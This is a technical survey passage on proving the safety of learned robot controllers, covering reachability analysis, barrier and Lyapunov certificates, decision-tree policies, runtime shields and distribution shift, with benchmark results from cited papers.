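Suppose a verifier proves that the robot never drives forward when an obstacle is within half a metre. The robot can still hit the obstacle, because at 2 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by at most 1 metre per second every second, it needs 2 metres to stop. It must start braking while the obstacle is at least 2 metres away, and the proof does not cover what it does at that distance. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *losing set* for the states from which a violation is unavoidable, such as those of a car already moving too fast to brake in time.

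Small errors add up too. If the robot drifts 1 centimetre towards a corridor wall at every step, no single command looks wrong, but after 50 steps it is half a metre off course.

In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained navigation policies in simulation. Their own method, VIA, limits the average cost of the worst runs instead of the average over all runs. After training, they checked states one at a time. For each state, they computed a range containing every command the policy could give under a bounded error in the sensor readings. The state passed if the whole range stayed within set safety margins.

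| Method | Runs ending in collision | Average cost | States that passed | States that passed in collision runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 (no safety constraint) | 15.0% | not given | 98.4% | 85.2% |
| RCPO (limits average cost) | 4.0% | 1.17 | 97.4% | 91.7% |
| CVaR-CPO (limits cost of worst runs) | 24.0% | 3.22 | 94.1% | 87.2% |
| VIA | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.1% | 94.4% |

RCPO had the lowest average cost but not the highest pass rate. He and colleagues conclude that the check detects risks that average cost misses. The check also misses risks that average cost detects. TD3 had a higher pass rate than RCPO but crashed almost four times as often, and most states passed even in runs that ended in a collision. The check covers one command at a time and does not account for where that command takes the robot.

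*Closed-loop verification* analyses the policy together with its environment. It needs a function f that gives the next state,

s_{t+1} = f(s_t, π(s_t)),

a set of possible starting states and a set of unsafe states. The aim is to prove that no run from the starting set ever reaches an unsafe state, or at least not within a given number of steps.

### Following every run at once

Reachability analysis follows all the runs at once. It starts with a box that contains every possible starting state, for example all positions within 5 centimetres of a mark on the floor. Bound propagation, the method from the previous section, gives a range that contains every command the policy could issue from that box. The analysis tool then uses the equations of motion to calculate a set of possible next states from the box and the range of commands, and encloses that set in a new box. It must also cover the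 states between two commands, or it could miss the robot crossing a narrow hazard. The tool repeats the process from the new box.

If the boxes avoid all unsafe states for T steps, every run is safe for T steps. The proof can also cover an unlimited run. Kresse and colleagues explain that if the set of states at one step lies entirely inside the previous step's set, later steps cannot reach any new states.

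If a box contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, because the box may also contain states that no run can reach. Better tools make inconclusive results less common but cannot eliminate them. Exact reachability is undecidable for sufficiently general systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches, so no algorithm can answer every reachability question about them.

In practice, the main difficulty is that the boxes grow. Let x be the robot's distance in metres from the centre line of a corridor, with negative values on the left. The policy gives the command u = −x, and the robot moves according to

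x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1u_t.

The robot therefore gets 10% closer to the centre at every step. Suppose it starts between −0.05 and 0.05 metres, an interval of width 0.1, so the command u lies in the same interval. If the tool treats x and u as independent, it computes that the next position lies between −0.055 and 0.055. The interval has grown by 10%, even though every real run has moved inwards. After 50 steps the computed width is 0.1 × 1.1^50, or about 11.7 metres, while the true width is about half a millimetre. The tool could not rule out a collision with either wall.

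Splitting the starting interval helps because each part starts out narrower. To bring the final width back down to 0.1 metres, the tool would need 118 parts. If a system had four state variables that each needed 118 parts, the tool would have to follow about 194 million boxes.

The alternative is to use a set shape that preserves the relation between position and command. A Taylor model, for example, writes each state variable as a polynomial in the starting state, plus a small interval for the error. In the corridor, the polynomial after one step is 0.9x, which is exact. A neural policy is not a polynomial, so each step adds to the error interval. Higher-degree polynomials can reduce this error, but with 12 state variables, a polynomial can have 455 terms at degree 3 and 6,188 at degree 5. Tools therefore often combine moderately accurate shapes with some splitting.

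### What reachability tools can prove

An annual contest called ARCH-COMP tests these tools on shared problems with neural controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe four tools and 12 benchmarks. Some of the results were:

| System | State variables | Requirement | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | Keep a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
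| Quadrotor | 12 | Reach a set height and stay near it, within 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s, CROWN-Reach in 58 min; JuliaReach could not |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | Avoid an obstacle and reach the goal in 6 s | CROWN-Reach proved it in 135 s, CORA in 412 s |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | The same | All four tools proved it, in 2.3 to 33 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Balance the pole almost perfectly from 8 s to 10 s | CORA proved it for a reduced set of starts |
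| Airplane | 12 | Keep position and angles within bounds for 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Obey a speed limit for 40 s | Unresolved |

The number of state variables does not determine how hard a problem is. CORA proved the 12-variable quadrotor property in half a minute, but the two hardest benchmarks have only four variables each. In the cart-pole problem, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so errors can accumulate over 500 steps in a 10-second run. CORA succeeded only after reducing the starting range of each variable to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original volume.

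Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the docking problem to its nonlinear safety requirement. The permitted speed rises in proportion to the distance from the other spacecraft, but speed and distance are nonlinear functions of the state variables. The starting conditions are also very close to the speed limit. The fastest permitted starting speed is 0.396 metres per second, and the limit at the closest starting position is 0.403, so an enclosure only 2% too wide would cross it. JuliaReach could prove the property after the range of starting velocities was halved.

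The quadrotor results depended heavily on the choice of method. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts. JuliaReach could prove the property only for a starting set 100 times narrower in each of six dimensions, a trillionth of the original volume.

Even a successful proof can cover less than the benchmark requires. In one benchmark, a collision-avoidance system advises a pilot to climb or descend, and safety must hold for every acceleration the pilot may choose over ten steps. With up to three options at each step, there can be up to 59,049 sequences of choices. The tools instead analysed a pilot who always picks the middle option, or one who always picks the option that brings the two aircraft closest together.

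Progress has been slow. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) found only one more verified instance than in 2024 on the same 12 benchmarks. In 2026 the four returning tools reached essentially the same verdicts as before, though JuliaReach was much faster on several problems, cutting its time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

The controllers are also small, with at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. Many learned by imitating an existing controller, and only the docking and navigation policies are explicitly described as trained with reinforcement learning. The contest is therefore better evidence about small neural controllers in general than about policies trained with safe reinforcement learning.

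### Replacing the long run with one condition

A safety certificate avoids following the run step by step. A *barrier function* h assigns a number to every state, and the safe set consists of the states where h is at least zero. If every state x_t in this set satisfies

h(x_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − α)h(x_t), with 0 < α ≤ 1,

the system can never leave it. If h(x_t) is zero or positive, the right-hand side is too, so h(x_{t+1}) is at least zero. The same argument then applies to the next step, and so on without end. After t steps, h is still at least (1 − α)^t times its starting value.

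For the braking robot, a suitable function is h = d − v²/2, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v²/2 is the distance needed to stop. At 2 metres per second and 3 metres from the obstacle, h is 1. At the same speed but half a metre away, h is −1.5, so the state is outside the safe set even though the robot has not touched anything. With α = 0.1, the robot may use at most 10% of its remaining margin at each step, so it must start braking early. With α = 1, it may use the whole margin in one step.

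The proof must also show that the safe set contains all the starting states and no forbidden ones. It then covers runs of any length, and over-approximation does not build up because the computation covers only one step.

A control barrier function establishes that every state in the safe set has some available action that satisfies the barrier condition, but not that the trained policy chooses such an action. To prove the policy safe, the verifier must check the policy's own actions, unless a shield corrects them at run time.

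A *Lyapunov function* V proves that the system settles at a goal state. V is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and satisfies

V(x_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x_t)

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. In the corridor example, V = x² works, because (0.9x)² = 0.81x². This one line of algebra proves that the robot approaches the centre, where interval arithmetic ended up with a range of 11.7 metres. States with V below some value ρ also form a set that the system cannot leave, provided the condition holds throughout it. If that set contains no hazards, the function proves safety as well.

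### Proving that a learned certificate is valid

Finding such a function is the hard part. Engineers can write one down for a simple braking robot, and they can use algebraic methods to search for one in systems described by polynomials. For more complicated systems, researchers often train a neural network to serve as the certificate.

Training checks the certificate's condition only at sampled states. In eight dimensions, a million samples are about as sparse as a grid with fewer than six points along each axis. The condition could fail anywhere between the samples, so the certificate is not a proof until a verifier has checked the condition over the whole region. Marzari and colleagues conclude that such methods "shift rather than eliminate the verification burden".

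The check is also more complicated than verifying a single decision. For a Lyapunov function V, the verifier must bound, in one calculation, V at the current state, the policy's action, the resulting motion, and V at the new state. The equations of motion often include sines and cosines, which are not piecewise linear.

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, made this feasible for several small systems. They trained the policy and the Lyapunov function together, using a fast search to find states that violated the Lyapunov condition and adding those states to the training data. They ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN only after training.

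Yang and colleagues also changed what the verifier has to prove. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a chosen box, then certified the largest set of the form V < ρ that fits inside it. The new method requires V to decrease only where V < ρ, and separately checks that the system does not leave the box from that region. In a two-dimensional example with V equal to the squared distance from the goal, the old method certified a circle covering 79% of a square box, while the new one certified the whole square.

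| System | Dimensions | Policy's hidden layers | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, full state known | 2 | Four of 8 neurons | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | Four of 8 neurons | 39 s |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | Three of 8 neurons | 94 s |
| Flat quadrotor, full state known | 6 | Two of 8 neurons | 1.1 hours |
| Flat quadrotor with a laser scanner | 8 | Two of 8 neurons | 8.9 hours |

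When the robot cannot measure its full state, a second network estimates it, and the errors in that estimate count as extra dimensions. Verification took almost a thousand times as long for the eight-dimensional quadrotor as for the two-dimensional pendulum, even though the quadrotor's policy network was half the size. Yang and colleagues name dimension as the remaining obstacle. The humanoid policy that Mestres and colleagues trained has thousands of times as many weights as these networks, and a humanoid has many more state variables than a planar quadrotor.

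Mistakes in the code can also invalidate a certificate. Yang and colleagues found that the code for an earlier method, DITL, left part of the intended region unchecked for a six-dimensional aircraft model. The code should have excluded only states where every variable was below 0.1, but it excluded any state where at least one was, which left out about 47% of the region. After the DITL researchers corrected the code, training no longer succeeded on this system.

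Verifying a barrier function in continuous time is harder because the condition also depends on the network's gradient, the rate at which its output changes with each input. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers the boundary of the safe set with small boxes and checks each one. The networks use ReLU neurons, whose gradient jumps from 0 to 1. Previous methods bounded this gradient and the robot's motion separately, then multiplied the two ranges, which loses the relation between them, as interval arithmetic does in the corridor. Hu and colleagues instead carry linear bounds through the multiplication. They report a 20% higher rate of verified boxes than earlier methods, in less total time.

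Verifying a higher share of the boxes is progress, but a barrier certificate requires the condition to be verified in every box. If the condition fails in an unverified box, the system may be able to leave the safe set there.

Other researchers have improved the bounds. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) verifies larger networks than exact satisfiability solvers can handle. *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tightens the gradient bounds for smooth activation functions such as tanh. Better bounds reduce the work per box, but the number of boxes still grows with each added dimension.

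### Requirements about order and time

Many tasks involve more than avoiding a set of states. A delivery robot might have to visit two offices repeatedly, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and eventually return to its charger. *Temporal logic* expresses such requirements exactly by adding operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The second requirement becomes "always, if the room is occupied, the robot is not in it". Marzari and colleagues describe how to verify such requirements, and Manganaris and colleagues give a similar office example.

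A verifier translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks which parts of the task are complete. It then combines the automaton with a model of the robot and the building, and searches the combined system for a run that breaks the requirement. This method, called model checking, gives either a proof or a counterexample.

The combined system can be enormous. A robot on a floor of 100 by 100 squares, with eight possible headings, has 80,000 states. If it must visit 20 rooms in any order, the automaton needs a state for each possible set of visited rooms, or about a million states, so the combined system has about 84 billion. A real robot also has continuous positions and speeds, which the verifier must first group into a finite number of regions, and this introduces over-approximation again.

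Signal temporal logic avoids some of this by working directly with numbers and time windows, as in "the battery stays above 20% for the next 60 seconds". It also measures how far a run is from violating or meeting the requirement, which helps in training and testing, but measuring sampled runs does not prove anything about other runs. Probabilistic methods bound the chance that a policy meets its specification, provided the model's transition probabilities are correct.

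Marzari and colleagues consider the lack of standard benchmarks for verification over many steps an open problem. ARCH-COMP has held eight contests with shared problems, but its organisers still distribute specifications as plain text and want a common format like the one for single decisions. In most of its 2026 problems, a controller must avoid some states or reach others within seconds, which is far simpler than the office task.

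### Policies with memory, attention or teammates

For a policy with memory, the verifier has to separate the memories that a real history could produce from those that could never occur. Suppose a robot's memory contains two numbers, one that becomes 1 after the robot sees a crate on the left and another that becomes 1 after it sees a crate on the right. If the corridor only ever contains one crate, the two numbers can never both be 1. But if the verifier represents the possible memories as a box in which each number ranges from 0 to 1, the box includes that impossible case. If the policy would do something dangerous there, the verifier reports a violation that could never happen.

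One common way around this is to follow the policy for a fixed number of steps from a known initial memory, but the proof then covers only those steps. Another is to divide the memory into a finite number of states, but 64 memory values with only two levels each give about 18 billion billion combinations. Marzari and colleagues point out that the problem would still be hard even if the verifier knew exactly which memories were possible, because describing the unsafe ones exactly is at least as hard as counting unsafe inputs for a network without memory.

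Transformers are hard to verify because attention is not piecewise linear and because their input grows as the run continues. With sixteen laser readings per step and a history of 100 steps, the network has 1,600 inputs, and verification requires knowing which combinations of them the policy and environment can produce together.

Proving a safety rule for each agent separately may not make the team safe. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and a verifier has proved that neither ever moves into a side it sees is occupied. If both are in the middle, both may follow this rule and still collide by moving to the free south side at the same moment.

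Marzari and colleagues define a violation by a cooperative team as a violation by at least one agent. A verifier can then check the agents separately and in parallel, but this only works if the individual rules prevent every joint accident. They leave open when individual rules are enough. A right-of-way rule could work in the corridor, provided the verifier also proves that both robots agree on which one has priority. Verifying the whole team at once avoids this problem, but ten quadrotors with 12 state variables each have 120 in total, ten times as many as the largest system in ARCH-COMP.

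### When the equations of motion are uncertain

All the closed-loop proofs above depend on f, the function that describes how the environment responds. In ARCH-COMP, the tools receive f as exact equations. One vehicle benchmark adds an unknown disturbance of at most 0.0001 to the acceleration. The airplane model leaves out separate aerodynamic forces.

A small change in the assumptions can reverse a verification result. Three tools proved that a neural network controlling a single pendulum met its requirement when the network updated its command every 0.05 seconds and held it in between. The fourth, immrax, found a violation for the same network and pendulum because it models the network as responding continuously.

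If nobody has reliable equations, engineers can learn a model f̂ from data and use that in the proof. The proof is then about f̂. To extend it to the real system, they need a number e such that f̂ never misses the true next state by more than e, anywhere the system might go. Reachability analysis adds e to the set at every step, while a barrier certificate has to meet a stricter condition,

h(f̂(x, π(x))) ≥ (1 − α)h(x) + Le,

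where L is the largest change in h per unit of distance. The extra term Le ensures that h still meets the original condition if the model is wrong by as much as e.

How much model error matters depends on the system and the analysis method. In the corridor, where the robot moves 10% closer to the centre at each step, an error of at most 1 centimetre per step never adds up to more than 10 centimetres. If the analysis widens its interval by 10% at every step, the same error adds about 11.6 metres to each side after 50 steps.

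Test data alone cannot show that the error bound e holds everywhere. If 1,379 random test states all have errors below 1 centimetre, an engineer can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.5% of states have larger ones. A run of 1,000 steps that visits states as often as the tests did could still contain about five larger errors, while the proof assumes there are none. An assumption of smoothness can extend the bound to states between the tested ones, but that assumption needs support too. The policy also affects which states occur, so it may lead the robot to states where the model is least accurate. A proof based on a learned model therefore holds only if the error bound does, and if the bound comes from samples, the conclusion is statistical.

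## Can a simpler policy or a runtime shield supply the proof instead?

Engineers can avoid part of the difficulty of verifying a neural network by replacing it with a policy that is easier to check. They can also leave the network unverified and use a shield, which checks each action just before the robot carries it out.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A decision tree picks an action through a series of tests, such as whether the obstacle is closer than 2 metres. The tests end at a leaf, which specifies one action. Because each test compares one variable with a threshold, each leaf covers a box of states. A tree with 769 nodes has 385 leaves, so a verifier has to consider at most 385 cases for one decision, far fewer than the combinations of neuron modes in even a small network.

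Decision trees are hard to train from rewards alone, so Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained a network first and then copied it into a tree in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their method, VIPER, records the network's actions in many states and trains a tree to predict them. It then runs the tree, whose mistakes lead to states the network never visited, and records what the network would have done there. It adds these examples to the data, trains a new tree and repeats, keeping the best tree at the end.

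An older method called DAGGER does the same but treats all mistakes alike. VIPER gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min over actions of Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the future reward the network expects from s, and Q(s, a) is the reward it expects if it takes action a first. The weight is the loss from the worst possible action. If that loss is 50 points at the top of a staircase and 1 point on open floor, VIPER draws the staircase example 50 times as often. The tree can then stay small and still be accurate where mistakes matter. To play the video game Pong perfectly, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967.

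For five game states, Bastani and colleagues calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree's action changed. This took less than 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, applied to a neural network for the same game, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Current verifiers are much faster than Reluplex, so the gap is probably smaller today.

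They also verified a 31-node tree over whole games of a simplified Pong. The tree had played perfectly in tests, but verification showed that it could lose when the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and missed. After adding one question at the top of the tree, they proved in under 5 seconds that it never loses. The original network did not fail in this case, so copying it into a tree had introduced the error.

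A proof about the tree does not apply to the network, so the engineer has to deploy the tree and accept any loss of performance. For a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes earned 4% less reward than its network, and Bastani and colleagues did not verify the tree. Trees of that size are also too large for a person to follow by hand, a criticism that *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes of VIPER. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

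### Retraining on the verifier's counterexamples

Decision trees are still hard to verify over long runs, because at every step the tree's thresholds split the set of reachable states into pieces with one action each, and the number of pieces grows. Bastani and colleagues proved only that their CartPole tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, checked six CartPole policies with near-perfect scores, three of them VIPER trees. All six passed for ten steps, but none passed for 200, and one passed for only 27. For one of the VIPER trees, 12 of 100 million random starting states led to a failure. A test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 0.01% chance of finding a failure.

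Their method retrains a tree on the failures the verifier finds. It traces each violation back several steps, to states where the policy may still have time to recover, and starts half of the new training runs there. It then verifies the new tree and keeps it only if the proof is at least as good as before. König and colleagues compared this method with the same loop started from ordinary states.

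| Task and measure | Before | With counterexamples | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: average steps proved safe, out of 200 | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: average reward, out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: runs that end with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar: average reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

The counterexamples help, but most of the improvement appears without them, so much of it comes from repeated retraining and checking. The verifier could not prove any CartPole policy safe for all 200 steps, and it ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 runs with counterexamples. The policies also lost 15% of their reward, probably because the new training runs stopped at step 200 while the score counts 500 steps. In MountainCar, "safe" means that a car reaches the top of a hill within 200 steps, so those proofs show that the policy completes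 the task, not that it avoids harm. CartPole has only four state variables, and MountainCar has two.

### Changing only the decisions that fail

Retraining can alter a policy everywhere and create new failures. Kresse and colleagues instead patch individual decisions. Their controllers are digital circuits that divide the states into cells and take the same action throughout each cell. When reachability analysis finds a possible violation, their method, ReachECO, looks for a different action at the last step before it. If the system is already in the losing set, where no action can prevent a violation, the method goes back one step and looks for an action that leaves a safe way to continue. It combines the changes for all the failures and leaves every other cell unchanged.

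In a cruise-control task, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in about 19 seconds each and proved them safe for runs of any length. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When the researchers also supplied the losing set, the repair took 2 seconds and changed about 8% of the controller's decisions. A comparison method that retrained the same kind of controller on its failures changed 97%.

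ReachECO also produced proofs for three controllers on the spacecraft docking task, which no ARCH-COMP tool settled in 2026. It changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, in the controller with the most unsafe behaviour. ARCH-COMP's own neural network for the task remains unverified, but the result suggests that a type of policy that is easier to check can help where better tools have not.

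In a third task, a car had completed 1,000 simulated runs safely, but the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. The repair took 42 seconds and changed 39 cells. Simulated runs almost never visited some of these cells, so the verifier may have found rare failures or false alarms. All three tasks have few state variables. The search also becomes slow when the mistake comes many steps before the violation. In a smaller version of the cruise-control task, it took 163 seconds without information about the losing set and 3 seconds with the full set.

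### How a shield changes an action

A shield can work with a policy of any size because it checks actions rather than analysing the network. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) sorts shields by whether they replace, project or mask unsafe actions.

Suppose a robot can turn at any rate from −2 to 2, but only rates from −1.2 to 1.2 are currently safe, and the policy proposes 1.8. A shield that uses *replacement* substitutes a safe action, either a random one or one from a failsafe controller that brakes. A shield that uses *projection* picks the safe action closest to the proposal, which is 1.2.

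*Masking* restricts the policy before it chooses. If the policy has a short list of actions, the mask sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others:

π_masked(a | s) = π(a | s) / (total probability of the safe actions).

If driving forward is unsafe, masking removes that action and rescales the probabilities of the others, so a policy that drives forward with probability 0.6, turns left with 0.3 and turns right with 0.1 would turn left with 0.75 and right with 0.25. For continuous actions, Krasowski and colleagues shrink the whole range to fit inside the safe one. The proposed rate of 1.8 becomes 1.08, but a rate of 1.0, which was already safe, becomes 0.6. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as changing an action only when necessary, so this form of masking does not qualify.

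Krasowski and colleagues tested the three types on a pendulum and a two-dimensional quadrotor with six state variables, using five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. No shielded policy broke a safety limit, but the unshielded algorithms still did after training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Projection sometimes failed because small numerical errors left the optimiser with no solution.

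### Why a shield has to look ahead

A shield that checks only the next state can let a robot move into a trap. In the grid below, a robot starts in row 1 and must move up one row at every step, either straight or diagonally, until it leaves through row 4.

| Row | Column A | Column B | Column C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (exit) | free | hazard | hazard |
| 3 | free | hazard | free |
| 2 | free | free | free |
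| 1 | | start | |

The moves from the start to C2 and then to C3 each look safe, but from C3 the robot can reach only B4 and C4, which are both hazards.

To find such traps, the shield's designer starts with the set W of all free cells and repeatedly removes the cells that offer no way to stay in it:

W_new = {s in W : at least one action leads from s into W}.

Exit cells stay in W because the run ends there. The first pass removes C3. The second removes C2, because its only other move leads to the hazard at B3. The third pass removes nothing, so W is final. The shield permits only moves that stay in W. It blocks the move from C2 to C3 and also the robot's entry into C2 at the start. Every cell in W has a permitted move to another cell in W, so a robot that starts in W always has a safe action. Krasowski and colleagues base their general safety proof on the same argument.

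If moves can go wrong, the shield works with probabilities. Suppose the robot goes straight 5% of the time when it tries to move diagonally. Going straight from the start leads to B2, where the robot must move diagonally to A3 and has a 5% chance of hitting the hazard at B3 instead. Trying to move diagonally from the start to A2 carries a risk of only 0.25%, because the robot hits the hazard only if two diagonal moves in a row go wrong. A shield with a risk limit of 1% would permit only the move to A2, and one with a limit of 0.1% would permit no move.

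*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that computes these risks once, before training, from a model of a grid world. In a grid with lava and slippery ground, the chosen risk limit determines how far the shield keeps the agent from the lava.

### Keeping a way out

The grid method has to list every state, which is impossible for a robot with continuous position and speed. Krasowski and colleagues report that one of the most general exact methods for continuous systems becomes infeasible beyond about four state variables. A barrier function can replace the list, but finding a valid one is hard.

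Many shields use a *backup policy* instead, such as "brake and stay put". At each step, the shield simulates the proposed action followed by the backup. If the simulated robot stays safe and reaches a state where it can remain safe indefinitely, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, it switches to the backup, which the previous step's check showed to be safe. This method, called model predictive shielding, only has to check one simulated run at a time.

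Model predictive shielding can be too cautious. The braking robot from the previous section needs 2 metres to stop. Even if its policy would swerve round an obstacle when it is 1 metre away, the shield intervenes at about 2 metres, because braking would soon be too late. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) attribute this caution to the shield checking whether the backup is safe, although the robot may never need it. A method called gatekeeper also simulates switching to the backup later, including after the robot has passed the obstacle. If any of these runs is safe, the policy stays in control. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy in control in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more.

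A better backup policy also reduces the caution. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) train one in simulation. They begin with a small *base set* of states, such as those close to level hovering, and prove that a simple controller can keep the robot there. A neural network then learns to bring the robot back to the base set from further away. The network scores β^N if the robot arrives safely in N steps and 0 if it fails, where β is less than 1. With β = 0.9, arriving in 5 steps scores 0.59 and arriving in 10 scores 0.35, so the network learns to bring the robot back quickly.

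The proof does not require verifying this network. A state counts as recoverable if a simulation of the backup from that state stays safe and ends in the base set within a fixed time. If the network performs badly, fewer states are recoverable and the robot has less freedom, but the proof still holds for the states that remain recoverable.

Yun and colleagues then train the task policy with a projection layer at its output. The layer replaces each action with the closest one that keeps a safe return available, and the training accounts for the layer's effect.

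They tested the method on a vehicle with three state variables and a quadrotor with ten. Each had to follow a path designed to leave the safe region. The quadrotor's path was a vertical loop that rose to 3.5 metres, above the 3-metre ceiling. The table gives results from 10,000 runs per method, with ten random seeds. "SAC" is soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm. The error is the typical distance from the path, measured only sideways for the vehicle.

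| Method | Safe runs, vehicle | Error | Safe runs, quadrotor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Barrier-function shield | 100% | 1.75 m | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
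| New method, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| New method, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

In the part of the quadrotor's range that mattered for the task, the learned backup raised the share of recoverable states from 60% to 84%, which explains much of its advantage over the hand-designed backup. For the vehicle, the researchers could also compute the largest possible safe set directly. When allowed more time to return, the learned backup covered 98% of that set at the one speed they examined.

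A high fixed penalty did surprisingly well, although it has no safety proof. Its worst violation on the quadrotor was 4 millimetres, and it followed the path more closely than every provable method except the one with a learned backup. With model predictive shielding, 2.2% of vehicle runs were unsafe despite its proof, so the test cannot have met all the proof's assumptions.

Ten state variables is an advance on four, but a humanoid has many more. Yun and colleagues argue that the computation their method requires grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. When they added two walls to the quadrotor task, the number of conditions the projection layer had to satisfy rose from 110 to 312, but the time per decision rose only from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds, and all runs remained safe.

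### What can go wrong with a shield

A policy that trains behind a shield may never learn to be safe by itself. When Yun and colleagues removed the shield, a projection layer, from their trained quadrotor policy, none of its runs were safe. When they instead added the layer only after training, every run was safe, but the quadrotor followed its path 41% to 45% less accurately. König and colleagues object to shields because a shield needs its own proof and must stay in place as long as the robot operates.

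Shields also complicate learning. If the policy proposes a turn of 1.8 and the shield changes it to 1.2, the reward could be credited to either action. Crediting 1.8 encourages the policy to propose unsafe actions, while crediting 1.2 trains it on an action it did not choose, which can disrupt algorithms such as PPO that assume the data come from the current policy. Krasowski and colleagues got the best results by crediting the proposed action and subtracting a penalty whenever the shield intervened. On the quadrotor, shielded policies trained this way earned more reward than the average unshielded policy.

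In *Guardian*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a guardian to project any action the learner proposes onto the set of safe actions. The learner estimates future reward using only safe actions, and the researchers prove that these estimates converge in an idealised version of the method. On 26 Atari games, the method scored 45% more than earlier methods that also combined recorded data with live play. However, it also changed how the learner samples its data, so the guardian may account for only part of the gain. The method also requires an existing rule for identifying safe actions.

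There may also be no safe action. The robot may start outside the recoverable set, or another vehicle may drive into it while it is standing still. Engineers often weaken the requirement so that unavoidable accidents caused by others do not count as violations. This is reasonable for assigning blame, but people can still get hurt when the system meets the weaker requirement.

The most serious objection is that the shield needs a correct model. The quadrotor proof assumes that the equations are known exactly and that there are no random disturbances, and Yun and colleagues have not tested the method on hardware. They reply that no formal guarantee is possible without prior knowledge of the system, as the example of the two identical doors also shows. Krasowski and colleagues add that the shield's model can be much simpler than the real system, as long as the model allows for everything the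 system might do.

If no such model exists, engineers can build a shield from data. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one batch of data to propose a set of safe states and a fresh batch to certify it, so that chance patterns in the first batch do not count as evidence. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic. A shield can also be a learned network with no guarantee, but its advantage over constrained training is then much less clear. *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Sauer, 2025), a master's thesis, compared the two approaches and found that either could be effective, depending on the task, and that tuning strongly affected the results.

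Even with a perfect model of the robot's motion, the shield needs accurate information about where the robot is and what surrounds it. If a dirty lens hides a hazard, the shield may approve a move into it. Krasowski and colleagues therefore conclude that the perception system needs verification too.

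## How much safety is lost when deployment differs from training?

Satisfied cost limits, proofs and shields all assume a particular environment, and the deployment environment can differ from it in at least four ways.

| Kind of shift | Example for the wheeled robot | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | Worn tyres slip more | The transition function P |
| Starting states | Runs begin in a crowded corridor instead of on open floor | The distribution of the first state |
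| Observations | A dirty lens hides a hazard | What the policy receives as input |
| Length of operation | One-hour training runs become eight-hour shifts | The number of steps |

One distribution shift can also cause another. For example, long hours of use wear down a robot's tyres, so it slips more and ends up in places it never visited in training.

Many statistical guarantees assume that deployment conditions match those in training. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses sampled runs to calculate upper and lower bounds on the probability that a policy breaks its safety constraints. The calculation requires the runs sampled in training to be representative of those in deployment, which the paper calls a "trivial assumption". This assumption is routine in this kind of statistics, but any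 of the differences listed in the table can make it false. The paper's introduction also lists a difference between training and deployment states among the obstacles to safety.

### How small differences add up

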